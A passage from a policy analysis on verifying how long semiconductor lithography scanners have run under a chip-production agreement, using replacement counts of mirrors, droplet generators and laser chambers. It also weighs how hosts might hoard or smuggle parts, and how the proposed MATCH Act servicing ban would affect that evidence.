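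In practice the failures are not fully independent. A failing generator can spray tin onto the collector, and an engineer who has already stopped the machine may replace both. Suppose one of the 1.8 collector replacements expected each year comes from a generator failure. The average total stays at 6.6, but some replacements now happen in pairs, and the false-alarm rate rises from about 4 percent to about 6 percent.

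*Multiple repairable systems under dependent competing risks with nonparametric Frailty* (2020) models three causes of failure in warranty repairs on 172 cars over each car's first 3,000 miles. The "frailty" in the title is a hidden factor that makes some cars fail more often than others. A scanner could have a similar hidden factor, such as poor cooling that shortens the life of several parts at once. A verifier who treated those parts as independent evidence of how much the scanner had run would be too confident.

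If the verifier has the wrong duty cycle or confuses two models of source, the expected numbers for both mirrors and generators will also be wrong. A tin balance that agrees with the generator count adds no independent evidence of firing, since both measure stream hours.

### What investigators have learned from cars

The closest civilian parallel is odometer fraud, in which a seller winds back a car's mileage. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, advises buyers to compare the mileage with maintenance records and to check that a car showing 20,000 miles or less still has its original tires. Wisconsin DOT's *Odometer tampering* suggests asking about replacement of parts that a low-mileage car would not normally need. Counting collectors relies on the same inference, but neither agency gives a false-alarm rate for it.

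Belgium has gone much further with service records. Garages must send the odometer reading and a description of the work to a central body, Car-Pass, after each job. Car-Pass' *Annual Report* for 2025 records almost 23 million new readings from 14,597 companies and other sources, 22 percent of them sent automatically by connected cars. New cases of odometer fraud have fallen from over 60,000 a year to 1,466 detected cases, which made up 0.12 percent of domestic sales and 0.50 percent of imports.

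Car-Pass works by comparing readings rather than counting parts, which suggests that a verifier should first collect the pulse count from every service report. Comparing these counts catches a counter that someone has wound back, because a later reading is lower than an earlier one. However, a counter that had run slow since its first day would still produce a smooth history, and only the wear on the parts would look wrong.

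Service records can also contain mistakes. *Driving with Data in the Motor City* (2020), a study of more than 25,000 maintenance jobs on Detroit's city vehicles, found no missing fields, but the odometer readings were noisy because technicians often entered them by hand. For the same reason, a single impossible pulse count in a scanner's file would be weak evidence of fraud.

Montag (2015), in *Identifying Odometer Fraud*, looked for fraud in about 250,000 Czech car advertisements, without using service records. The usual statistical test checks whether last digits are evenly distributed, because people are bad at inventing random numbers. But honest sellers round their mileage, which also makes the last digits uneven, so Montag applied the test only to readings that sellers had clearly not rounded, and found more suspicious patterns among imported cars. A test on scanner parts would likewise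 first need data from fabs that nobody suspects, to learn what honest reporting looks like.

None of this work uses the number of parts a machine has consumed to estimate how long it has run, and no published study appears to have done so for scanners. ASML could test the method fairly easily by hiding the pulse counts of some machines from its analysts and asking them to estimate the counts from parts consumption alone.

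### Warning or later confirmation?

The time needed to detect an overrun depends mostly on the size of the fleet. If failures are random, the verifier can detect the overrun in the illustration once it would expect six mirror swaps, because it would find about 15. Reaching six expected swaps takes more than three years with one scanner, but only four months with ten.

In four months, ten scanners could complete about 130,000 undeclared wafers. This assumes that each scanner gains 3,000 firing hours a year, or about 5,000 running hours, as in the illustration. It also assumes that each scanner makes 160 exposures an hour and each wafer needs 20 exposures. The number would be about twice as high with ASML's planned source, which is expected to expose 330 wafers an hour, according to heise online.

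If mirrors lasted longer, the evidence would take longer to accumulate. Panici and Ruzic calculate that a mirror in a 500 W source would last 625 Gp if the fab replaced it only once its reflectivity had fallen by half, and they mention an industry target of 1,000 Gp. Ten scanners would then need about a year to reach six expected swaps at 625 Gp, and 20 months at 1,000 Gp. Droplet generators and DUV chambers would give earlier evidence if their lives stayed much shorter than the mirrors'.

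A verifier could check the count every month instead of waiting for the end of the year, but each extra check is another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold would have to be higher. An overrun that begins partway through monitoring calls for a different test. *A multiple filter test for the detection of rate changes* (2013) describes one that compares the number of events in neighboring stretches of a record, using stretches of several lengths. The verifier would not need to know how long a mirror lasts, only that its life had not changed. The test would not detect an overrun that had been going on since the first day.

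Whether this evidence would reveal an overrun in time depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent. The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components, which is about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* recounts that in 1977 an advisory group proposed numbers for the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false-alarm probability, as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. No chip agreement has yet set such numbers for scanner hours.

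A leading-edge wafer typically spends about three months in the fab, and its chips then need packaging and installation in a data center. Parts records could therefore reveal a large overrun across ten or more scanners at about the time the first undeclared chips were ready to use. A 20 percent overrun, or a large one on a single machine, would probably go undetected until the chips had been running for years.

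## How could a host obtain or save parts outside the records?

The tests described so far depend on the verifier knowing about every part a scanner used. A host planning an overrun could hoard parts before monitoring begins, strip idle machines, repair worn parts itself, make copies, or buy on the gray market (the trade in genuine, used or copied parts outside the maker's authorized channels). The verifier needs a different check for each route.

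### Hoarding before monitoring begins

Take again the host that declares 2,000 firing hours a year for each EUV scanner but runs 5,000. At 50 kHz, the 3,000 undeclared hours use 540 Gp, or 2.7 mirrors at 200 Gp each. For ten machines over three years, the host needs

$$\frac{10 \times 3 \times 540}{200} = 81 \text{ hidden mirrors}$$

A host could easily store 81 spare mirrors. They weigh about 3.5 tonnes in all, and if each one sits in a crate a meter on a side, stacks three high would cover 27 square meters. It would be harder to buy them unnoticed. Ten scanners running 5,000 hours a year use 45 mirrors a year, so a host that wanted 81 spares after three years of preparation would have to order 72 a year. ASML would probably notice orders 60 percent above what the machines need, but before an agreement exists, it would have little reason to refuse them.

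Hoarding becomes easier as mirrors last longer. The host would need 26 mirrors if each lasted 625 Gp, or 17 if each lasted the industry target of 1,000 Gp. A stock of 17 mirrors for ten scanners could look like an ordinary reserve of spares.

Tin is even easier to obtain or save outside the records. If the source fires for 60 percent of the time its tin stream flows, 3,000 firing hours take 5,000 stream hours and 65 kg of tin. The whole three-year overrun needs about two tonnes, a cube roughly 65 cm on a side and no wider than a collector. That much ordinary tin would probably cost less than $100,000, and inspectors would not reliably find such a small stockpile in any realistic inventory.

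Droplet generators are the hardest of the three parts to hoard. Each lasts 700 stream hours, so the overrun would take about 214 of them. The host needs every part that wears out, so the overrun can last only until the scarcest part is gone. A host with 81 mirrors but only 70 generators would have to stop after about a year. A verifier can therefore concentrate on whichever part is hardest to hoard and does not need to find the tin.

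A fab with DUV machines would need fewer parts. In the earlier example of 20 scanners, each laser fired for 1,190 more hours a year than declared, which is 25.7 Gp. Over three years, the 20 lasers would need about 39 extra services in total, at one per 40 Gp. The fab would have to hoard 39 discharge chambers, or 77 if each laser has two chambers that wear out at the same rate.

### What Chinese firms have stockpiled

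Chinese chipmakers have been building up stocks for years because they fear losing access to foreign suppliers. Nikkei Asia's *China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions* reported in autumn 2020 that SMIC had bought more than a year's worth of consumable parts. SMIC was also creating a shared reserve with other Chinese chipmakers and had set up a central warehouse for it. An inspector who counted only the parts inside a fab would miss such a reserve.

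The buying grew after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022. In *Tech war*, Che quotes a supply-chain source who said in early 2023 that one equipment firm in Beijing had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components. Che adds that there was little hard data on stockpiling at the time.

Customs figures later showed a surge in machine purchases. China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to Cao in the South China Morning Post. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir says purchases from ASML caused a jump in Dutch exports to China. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US Congress, puts China's purchases of ASML's immersion DUV scanners at 90 in 2024, up from 15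 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

These figures are weaker evidence of hoarded parts than they may seem, because they cover whole machines, many of which went into new production lines. McGuire, who argues for stricter controls, calls the purchases stockpiling but also expects the scanners to form the core of China's AI chip production. A scanner left in its crate can still serve as a complete set of spare parts. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, point out that a buyer can have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab.

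Fear of sanctions is a legitimate reason to hold spares, so a large stock does not show that a host plans to cheat. An agreement that penalized large stocks would give even honest hosts a reason to hide them. A better agreement would let every host declare the parts it holds by a fixed date, without penalty, and would treat only parts that turn up later as violations.

### Would stored parts still work?

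No maker appears to have published a shelf life for collectors. Sealed in dry nitrogen, a mirror's coating should last for years, since moisture and oxygen are probably the main threats to it at room temperature. Droplet generators and discharge chambers contain seals that harden with age, but a capable workshop could replace those. Storage does add some risk. Nikon's *Refurbished Equipment* warns that buyers of lithography machines from third parties cannot be sure how the equipment was maintained and stored. (Nikon sells refurbished machines itself, so it has a reason to stress this.)

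A design change may make hoarded parts useless before age does. If ASML introduces a new collector or droplet generator that requires other changes to the source, the old parts will fit only machines without the upgrade, so a host that relies on them would have to decline it. This would look odd, because an honest host under a limit on hours should want a source that exposes more wafers per hour. The verifier could ask ASML which customers had declined upgrades and examine those customers' parts more closely.

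Even with a part in good condition, the host may still need ASML to make it work. Replacing a collector or droplet generator means realigning the droplets, laser and mirror. If this requires an ASML engineer or ASML's software, fitting each hidden part creates a new record. But ASML has been making this work easier, for example by removing the manual laser adjustment from collector swaps.

ASML could also have the scanner reject any part whose serial number the company has not released for that machine. Phone and tractor makers already use similar locks to control repairs. It is unclear whether EUV scanners have one. A lock would block even parts hoarded years earlier, if the host could not alter the software. But hosts would have good reason to object, because the same lock would let ASML, or a government with power over it, shut down a fab by refusing to release parts.

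Experience with DUV machines suggests that calibration alone is a weak barrier. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had been upgrading their older ASML immersion scanners. According to a summary by Tom's Hardware, *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, the fabs obtained wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems through secondary markets. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts without ASML. Nobody has reported similar work on a production EUV scanner.

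### Checking the opening inventory

A verifier could counter hoarding by counting every part the host holds when monitoring begins. The count would have to include parts inside the machines and how worn they are. Ten scanners that start with new mirrors can fire 2,000 Gp before needing a replacement, while ten with half-worn mirrors can fire 1,000 Gp. A verifier who recorded only the spares on the shelf would miss this difference, which equals more than 5,500 hours of firing.

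A physical count finds only what the host shows the inspectors or what they discover themselves. For EUV parts, though, the verifier has a second method, because every genuine collector came from ASML. The maker's history should show how many the host ought to have:

$$\text{missing} = \text{delivered} - \text{returned} - \text{fitted now} - \text{declared spares} - \text{documented scrap}$$

For instance, ASML might have delivered 300 mirrors to a host over the years and received 200 back. If inspectors find ten in the machines and six on the shelf, and there are papers for three broken ones, 81 mirrors are missing. (The delivery total has to include the mirrors that came with the scanners.)

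The weakness is that before the agreement, nobody had to prove that a broken mirror was destroyed, so a host could say it had thrown the missing 81 away. That would be hard to believe of parts this expensive, but a claim about 17 mirrors would be more plausible. The verifier could compare the host's return rate with those of other customers. If they returned 95 percent of their mirrors and this host returned only 70 percent, the host would need to explain the difference.

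A host may start to hoard parts as soon as negotiations look serious, so the verifier should examine several years of deliveries, including a period before anyone expected an agreement. A jump in orders with no new scanners and no rise in output would be a warning sign.

For DUV machines, the same reconstruction would be much less complete, and it would need records from ASML, Nikon, Canon, the two main laser suppliers and dealers in used equipment.

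### One-for-one exchange

Once monitoring has begun, the maker can keep the host's stock of parts from growing by delivering a new part only when the host returns the worn one. Fabs need spares on site, so the agreement could allow a fixed pool of them and give the host, say, 30 days to return each part it replaces.

ASML already takes back a lot of equipment. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, writes that the company buys back outdated machines and reuses their modules in newer models. Customers can decline to sell, just as they can decline Cymer's discount for returning laser modules, but an exchange under an agreement would have to be compulsory.

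The main loophole is that a host could falsely report that a collector had shattered and keep it. The rule should therefore require the host to return the fragments, which a repair center could weigh and identify from their coating. The center would also have to check that each returned part is genuine, since a host could return a poor copy and keep the original.

The exchange must also cover every fab through which the host could get parts. Patel and colleagues describe an automated track that carries wafers between two neighboring SMIC fabs, although US rules restrict only one of them. If wafers can move between such buildings, so can spare parts. An exchange limited to declared AI chip fabs would let the host order extra parts through a fab next door.

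### Taking parts from idle machines

An agreement that limits production will leave some scanners idle, and the host could use their parts to keep other machines running. In Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, an unnamed industry executive said in April 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. It is unclear from the article how common this was or whether the machines were scanners.

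A donor machine provides few of the parts that wear out steadily. It contains only one collector mirror, for example. If each of the 26 decommissioned EUV machines on ASML's list still had a collector with half its life left, together they would provide 2,600 Gp, which would cover ten overrunning scanners for less than six months.

A donor machine is more valuable for parts that rarely fail. McGuire puts the number of parts in an EUV scanner at more than 100,000, and one retired machine has a spare for nearly all of them. Stripping machines would therefore help a host most with breakdowns, when it would otherwise have to call the maker and explain why it needed the part. A host could also hoard the mirrors and generators that wear out regularly, and use a stripped scanner for unexpected failures.

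The pool of retired DUV scanners is larger. Powers writes that more than 5,000 ASML machines were in use at the end of 2022, about 95 percent of those sold in the previous 30 years. That would leave roughly 260 out of use, and probably few of them are supervised.

Inspectors would treat a retired machine as a store of parts, listing the serial numbers of its main modules, sealing the covers and coming back from time to time. Better still, the owner could return the collector, the droplet generator and the laser modules to the maker when the machine is retired. This is practical for EUV because there are few retired machines and ASML says it knows where they all are. For idle scanners that a host expects to use again, inspectors would have to rely on seals and regular visits.

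### Repairing parts locally

A host that can restore worn parts needs a much smaller hoard. The 81 hidden mirrors in the example provide 81 mirror lives. If a workshop can recoat each mirror four times, each has five lives, and 17 mirrors provide 85. Four recoatings is an optimistic figure for the host because it comes from small test samples that Platonov and colleagues stripped and recoated, but it shows why a few unreturned mirrors could matter a great deal.

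Other parts may need less special equipment. A DUV laser chamber mostly needs cleaning and new electrodes made of materials that resist fluorine. A droplet generator needs a clean filter and a nozzle with an opening a few micrometers wide, and the nozzle would be the harder of the two. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems*, the company takes old DUV scanners apart, repairs and tests each module separately, and reassembles the scanners. This modular design also makes the work easier for independent repairers, though they would have to build their own test equipment.

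One-for-one exchange is the best answer here as well, because a host can't refurbish a mirror it has already returned to the maker. The agreement could also require hosts to declare any machine that can coat a mirror 65 cm across. Few such machines exist, and their makers would know who bought them. Workshops for laser chambers would be much harder to find, since they look like other precision workshops.

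### Buying on the gray market

The market in used chipmaking equipment is large and secretive. Namdar and Saénz (2024), in *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, cite an estimate that it is worth at least $10 billion a year. They collected 7,927 listings from nine online platforms, including 177 for lithography equipment. Only 36 of the lithography listings gave a location, mostly in East Asia and the Pacific. Sellers shared little about a machine's repair history, so a used scanner may arrive without the service records a verifier would rely on.

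In 2021, a source in the trade told Nikkei that nearly 90 percent of used machines appeared to be going to China, according to TechSpot's *China turns to Japan for semiconductor equipment, avoiding US restrictions*. In 2022, Nikkei Asia's *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment* reported that prices for used lithography machines had doubled in two years. Buyers could get a used machine within about a month, while a new one took a year or more. A gray market this quick could supply an unplanned overrun.

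These reports concern older DUV machines. EUV parts are much scarcer, because few companies own EUV scanners and ASML supplies them all. A genuine collector mirror on the gray market must have come from one of those companies, a retired machine, a repair center or a supplier. If exchange rules applied to every owner of an EUV scanner, each missing mirror would show up as a shortfall somewhere. Rules that covered only the suspected host would fail, because another company could sell it parts without breaking any rule.

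This requires serial numbers, because product numbers are unreliable. Namdar and Saénz explain that manufacturers sometimes give identical items different product numbers and that descriptions often change as an item passes between sellers. A verifier who searched sales listings by part name would miss many sales and count others twice.

### How ASML parts reached Russia

Russian companies have obtained ASML equipment through the gray market despite sanctions. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024), which draws on Russian customs declarations and public registers, reports that AK Microtech imported ASML equipment until it came under Western sanctions in July 2023. In August, another company, Krafttek, began declaring such imports, and by late December it had brought in 16 types of ASML equipment worth $1.8 million in total. The items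 were about 20 years old and came from obsolete machines that their owners had taken apart and sold in pieces on online marketplaces.

The Dutch newspaper Trouw found 170 imports of parts for ASML's PAS 5500, a DUV model from the 1990s, in Russian customs documents for 2022 and 2023 (Sterling, 2024, *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw*). According to Trouw, the buyers used Chinese middlemen, whom it could not trace. ASML said it sells nothing to Russia and does not deal with Russian distributors. Reuters could not independently verify Trouw's findings. Ekonomichna Pravda's account supports them, but it also relies on Russian customs data.

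Journalists drew much the same inference from these parts as a verifier would. Van Gerven (2024), in *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces*, writes that the imports suggest Russia has one or more active production lines. Experts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia uses old ASML machines to produce microchips for weapons against Ukraine* say that a machine can break down after only a year without new parts. Nobody tried to estimate how many hours the machines had run, which would have been impossible because the 170 imports covered many different parts for an unknown number of scanners.

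The Russian case is a poor guide to EUV because it involved the PAS 5500. Powers counts about 1,800 of these machines still in use, so old parts are in steady supply and many people know how to fit them. But the case does show that blocking one importer achieves little when another can take over within weeks, and that purchases made outside the maker's channels can still appear in customs records.

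### What customs data can show

Customs descriptions are often too vague to identify a part. Krafttek's declarations included "drinking water purification equipment" made by ASML, which presumably belonged to a scanner's water system. The same problem arose in late 2025, when the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied essential parts to a Chinese military research institute. According to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*, the company called them older, generic parts, and Nieuwsuur could not determine which type of DUV machine the institute had. In *ASML deserved better*, van der Lugt objects that the program did not identify the parts or the systems they were for.

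An investigator can sometimes learn more by comparing several countries' records. The American research group C4ADS (2025) and the Belarusian Investigative Center traced a used etching machine to a sanctioned Russian chipmaker. Russian trade records showed it leaving Taiwan under the name of a Hong Kong seller, with a Belarusian company as the payee. A few weeks later, the Belarusian company delivered the chipmaker an etching machine with the same net weight, 5,932 kg. But C4ADS had no access to Taiwan's records and could not say for certain who had sent the machine.

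Matching shipments by weight works well for a six-tonne machine that few people ship, but it would not help with collector mirrors, which all weigh about the same. A verifier could follow one mirror from country to country only if customs forms carried serial numbers.

Import totals by country can also mislead. Nikkei Asia's 2026 analysis found that China imported about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly from the United States in 2025, $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia. Yet the three largest American equipment makers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years. Services and different accounting periods may explain some of the gap, but a verifier who looked only at shipments from the United States would have missed most of the trade.

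Customs data can confirm that a delivery in the maker's files crossed the border, or reveal a new importer with no obvious reason to buy laser chambers. But they cannot rule out other imports, so they are more useful for checking a suspicion than for counting parts.

### Could a host make its own parts?

The most advanced known attempt to copy EUV technology has depended on old parts. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, describes a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. By December it was producing EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

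The same two people said that China had salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through secondhand markets, sometimes using intermediaries to hide the buyer. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling components from EUV and DUV machines. Reuters also found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025, though it does not say that any of this was EUV equipment. Reuters does not identify the salvaged parts, so it is unclear whether they included collectors or droplet generators.

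*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that having such parts gives a country much less than people fear. An EUV machine has to keep thousands of interdependent processes within extremely narrow tolerances, and a small deviation in temperature, vibration or contamination can spoil the chips. Engineers who take a module apart can learn how it works and see some of the designers' choices, but this does not teach them how to make all the modules work together, which ASML learned through years of trial and error. They also lack ASML's relationships with suppliers and its ability to maintain the machines.

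Others think these obstacles will only delay China. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was "just a question of timeline", since commercial EUV machines now exist and China is not starting from zero. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also says China could catch up, and lists access to components among the factors that would speed this up. The two views are compatible. The prototype fits Gilli and colleagues' argument so far, because it makes light but no chips, but it also shows that salvaged parts and experienced people can take a country further than many analysts expected.

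However, Gilli and colleagues consider a country trying to reproduce and run the technology without the maker's help. A company like TSMC already has working EUV scanners and people who have run them for years. To hide an overrun, it would only have to fit a standard part into a machine designed for it. Lack of knowledge, a serious obstacle to copying a scanner, is therefore a much smaller obstacle to using hoarded parts.

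Copied parts are a more immediate concern for DUV. A Taiwanese executive told Nikkei Asia in 2026 that there were Chinese versions of every foreign chipmaking tool, material and component, though perhaps less durable or reliable ones. Even a poor copy can defeat a parts count. If a Chinese laser chamber lasts half as long as Cymer's, the fab can use twice as many, and none of them will appear in Cymer's records.

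China is also starting to make complete DUV scanners. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass production and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV scanners in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, and the Chinese machines still need further testing. But the maker belongs to the same state that may be hosting the machines, so its service records would be little more independent than the fab's own log.

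Inspectors can detect copied parts only by looking inside the machines. A chamber without a known serial number, or one made from the wrong alloy, would stand out in a laser that the host claims to maintain with genuine parts. If the agreement allows domestic parts, their manufacturers would have to accept the same inventories and exchanges as ASML and Cymer. For domestic scanners, the verifier would probably do better to install its own pulse counter from the start.

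### Finding parts hidden before the agreement

Most of these checks control what happens after monitoring begins. A stock that the host has already hidden escapes many of them.

| Check | If the stock was hidden beforehand |
|---|---|
| Physical count of the opening inventory | Fails unless inspectors find the store |
| Opening inventory checked against the maker's past deliveries | Can reveal missing EUV parts; much weaker for DUV |
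| One-for-one exchange | Fails, but keeps the stock from growing |
| Sealed stores for declared spares | Fail |
| Customs data | Mostly fail, since the imports were legal and looked ordinary |
| Monitoring of retired machines | Fails for parts removed earlier |
| Serial numbers of parts fitted in machines | Still work |

Serial numbers still work because a hidden mirror is useful only inside a scanner. In the example, 2.7 of the 4.5 mirrors that each scanner uses in a year come from the hoard. An inspector who examines a scanner at a random moment therefore has about a 60 percent chance of finding a mirror that is not on the list. Checking three scanners raises the chance of finding at least one to

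$$1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$$

This is far better than anything the replacement counts could achieve on three machines.

The host's best response would be to put the declared mirrors back before the inspectors arrive. A swap takes perhaps eight hours on the newer sources, and a fab has a limited number of trained engineers, so inspectors would have to give less notice than the swaps would take. Opening a source to read a serial number would also stop production, which the host would resist. Inspectors might avoid this by identifying mirrors from pictures of the collector's surface, taken without opening the machine, if each mirror has its own pattern of splashes and worn areas. Nobody appears to have tested whether these patterns are distinctive enough.

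A host could also engrave a declared mirror's serial number on a hidden one. But the hidden mirror would have a different pattern of wear. If a mirror with that serial number looked cleaner in June than in March, with no record of cleaning in between, that would reveal the switch.

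## Does a ban on servicing help or harm the evidence?

The maker can keep collecting records only while the host needs its engineers. If ASML's engineers leave a fab for good, nobody outside the host's control records which part went into which machine, and ASML probably stops receiving the pulse count remotely too. A host can bring this about by training its own staff to replace ASML's. A government can also order the engineers out, as a bill before the US Congress may do for many of China's DUV scanners.

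### How long do scanners run without the maker?

The most specific public estimate for DUV comes from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It argues that ending maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion DUV fleet within a year. Its evidence is one unnamed expert's statement that ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months. That shows how often ASML services the machines, but not what happens if it stops or if someone else services them.

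The published lifetimes of laser parts allow a rough check. In the earlier example of heavily used DUV lasers, a 40 Gp discharge chamber lasted about ten months. If the chambers in a fleet ranged evenly from new to worn out and no fab had a spare, about 60 percent of the lasers would need a new chamber after six months without deliveries, and all of them would after ten months.

This fits the CNAS estimate, but the result depends heavily on spares. If every laser had one spare chamber and someone to fit it, only about a fifth of the fleet would have run out after a year. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already held more than a year's worth of consumable parts in 2020, so the estimate probably fits a less prepared fab better.

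A scanner can also keep running while its performance declines. If nobody calibrates it properly, successive layers line up less accurately, which is a particular problem when a fab splits one layer over several exposures. The machine might run for as many hours as before but produce fewer working chips. Under an agreement that used running hours to estimate the fab's chip output, the estimate would then be too high.

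Foreign engineers have left Chinese fabs before, but neither of the best-known cases clearly shows how long machines in routine use would last without their maker's service. In late 2018 the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a new maker of memory chips. Engineers from American toolmakers left, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled, which shows how hard it is to start a fab without suppliers. In October 2022 American toolmakers also withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC. It kept producing, and in 2023 analysts found a new, more advanced YMTC chip on sale. But ASML could still send engineers who were not American, so YMTC's scanners probably never went without their maker's service.

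At an event in November, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that some of ASML's peers had stopped servicing their machines and that the fabs using them were still running normally (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). The article does not identify the peers or the fabs. If the machines were etching or inspection tools, they may be easier to maintain than scanners.

No public case shows how long an EUV scanner can run without ASML's support, but without spares it would stop much sooner than a DUV scanner. A droplet generator that lasts 1,000 hours would wear out after six weeks of constant flow. How long the scanner could run after that would depend on the host's stock of parts and on whether its staff could fit and align them.

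### What the current rules allow

Since October 2022, American citizens, residents and companies have needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, and servicing lithography machines counts as support. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later the US government exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in close allies such as the Netherlands, so this rule no longer stops most of ASML's American staff from servicing machines in China. Other rules still require licenses for many American parts going to companies on the US Entity List, such as SMIC.

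Software falls under separate limits. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, describes a December 2024 US rule that restricts software for adapting DUV machines to repeated exposures. It says Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for this purpose.

The Netherlands has required export licenses for the more advanced immersion scanners since September 2023, and for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, since September 2024. Press reports said ASML also held Dutch licenses for service and spare parts in China, which would expire at the end of 2024. The Dutch government presumably renewed at least some of them, because CNAS wrote a year later that ASML was still servicing machines there. If ASML's applications list parts and quantities, the Dutch government already has some of the data a verifier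 would want, in files the host cannot edit.

### What the MATCH Act would ban

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, could end this service. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on April 2. As introduced, it would give US agencies 60 days to list the machines and fabs it covers. The agencies would also press allies that make such machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt matching controls. If an ally had not adopted them after 150 days, the United States would impose its own controls on that ally's exports. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

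The Act would require a license for servicing at a covered fab, and officials would have to follow a policy of denying it. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office, lists the main targets as all fabs run by SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A second set of controls would cover immersion DUV scanners anywhere in China, except in existing foreign-owned fabs. The Act would expire after five years.

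The ban defines servicing broadly, to include repair, calibration, diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice, "whether in-person or remote". ASML would therefore no longer be able to monitor the machines remotely or send engineers to them. The controls would also apply to foreign products containing any controlled American content. Cymer builds its lasers in California, so the pulse-based contracts that provide the best evidence of how much DUV machines have run would be among the easiest for the US government to stop.

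The deadlines give hosts time to stock up, a risk the bill mentions. The 20 heavily used scanners in that example need about 24 chambers a year. To stockpile an extra year's supply within 150 days, the fab would have to order chambers about 3.4 times as fast as it uses them. With the full extension, 2.5 times would be enough. Fabs have known about the bill since April, so some have probably already started stockpiling.

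Congress has softened the bill as it has moved forward. Freifeld reported for Reuters on April 16 that a scaled-back version kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill six days later (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the bill would still have banned servicing of installed machines at that stage. By November it was part of the Senate's annual defense bill.

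On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a Democratic senator's warning that the MATCH Act might be left out of the defense bill and delayed until the next year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the bill's text with the act included. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who testified on Chinese purchases of DUV scanners, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still block exports of several critical tools. Their article does not mention servicing, so it is unclear whether the servicing provision survived.

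The Dutch government opposes the bill. In November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government had called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners.

### Would a ban slow China down or help it?

Fedasiuk and Torres want three measures: limits based on what a scanner can do rather than what the buyer says it is for, a presumption against exports of advanced lithography machines to China, and an end to servicing for scanners above the same technical limits. If servicing continues, they argue, China's existing machines could keep running indefinitely and undermine the other two measures. They estimate that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024 could alone support several million wafers a year, so a ban on new sales would leave a lot of capacity in place.

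Fedasiuk and Torres base their case for the service ban on the same six-month maintenance interval that CNAS uses. CNAS states that only ASML can provide this maintenance, while Fedasiuk and Torres write that ASML "often" does, which leaves open the possibility that others do it too. CNAS also argues that a ban would force China to divide its few expert lithography engineers between old machines and new designs. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that those engineers could keep at least some of the old machines running.

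ASML replies that restrictions speed up Chinese substitutes. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said this about the MATCH Act in October, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Fouquet added in November that another company would take over the servicing as soon as ASML left. ASML has a lot of money at stake. It expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the usual estimate of the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Still, independent engineers have already upgraded ASML scanners in China without the company's help, which makes Fouquet's prediction more believable than Dassen's. A ban would give China another reason to build its own scanners, but China has been trying for more than a decade, so it is hard to say how much a ban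 would speed up that work.

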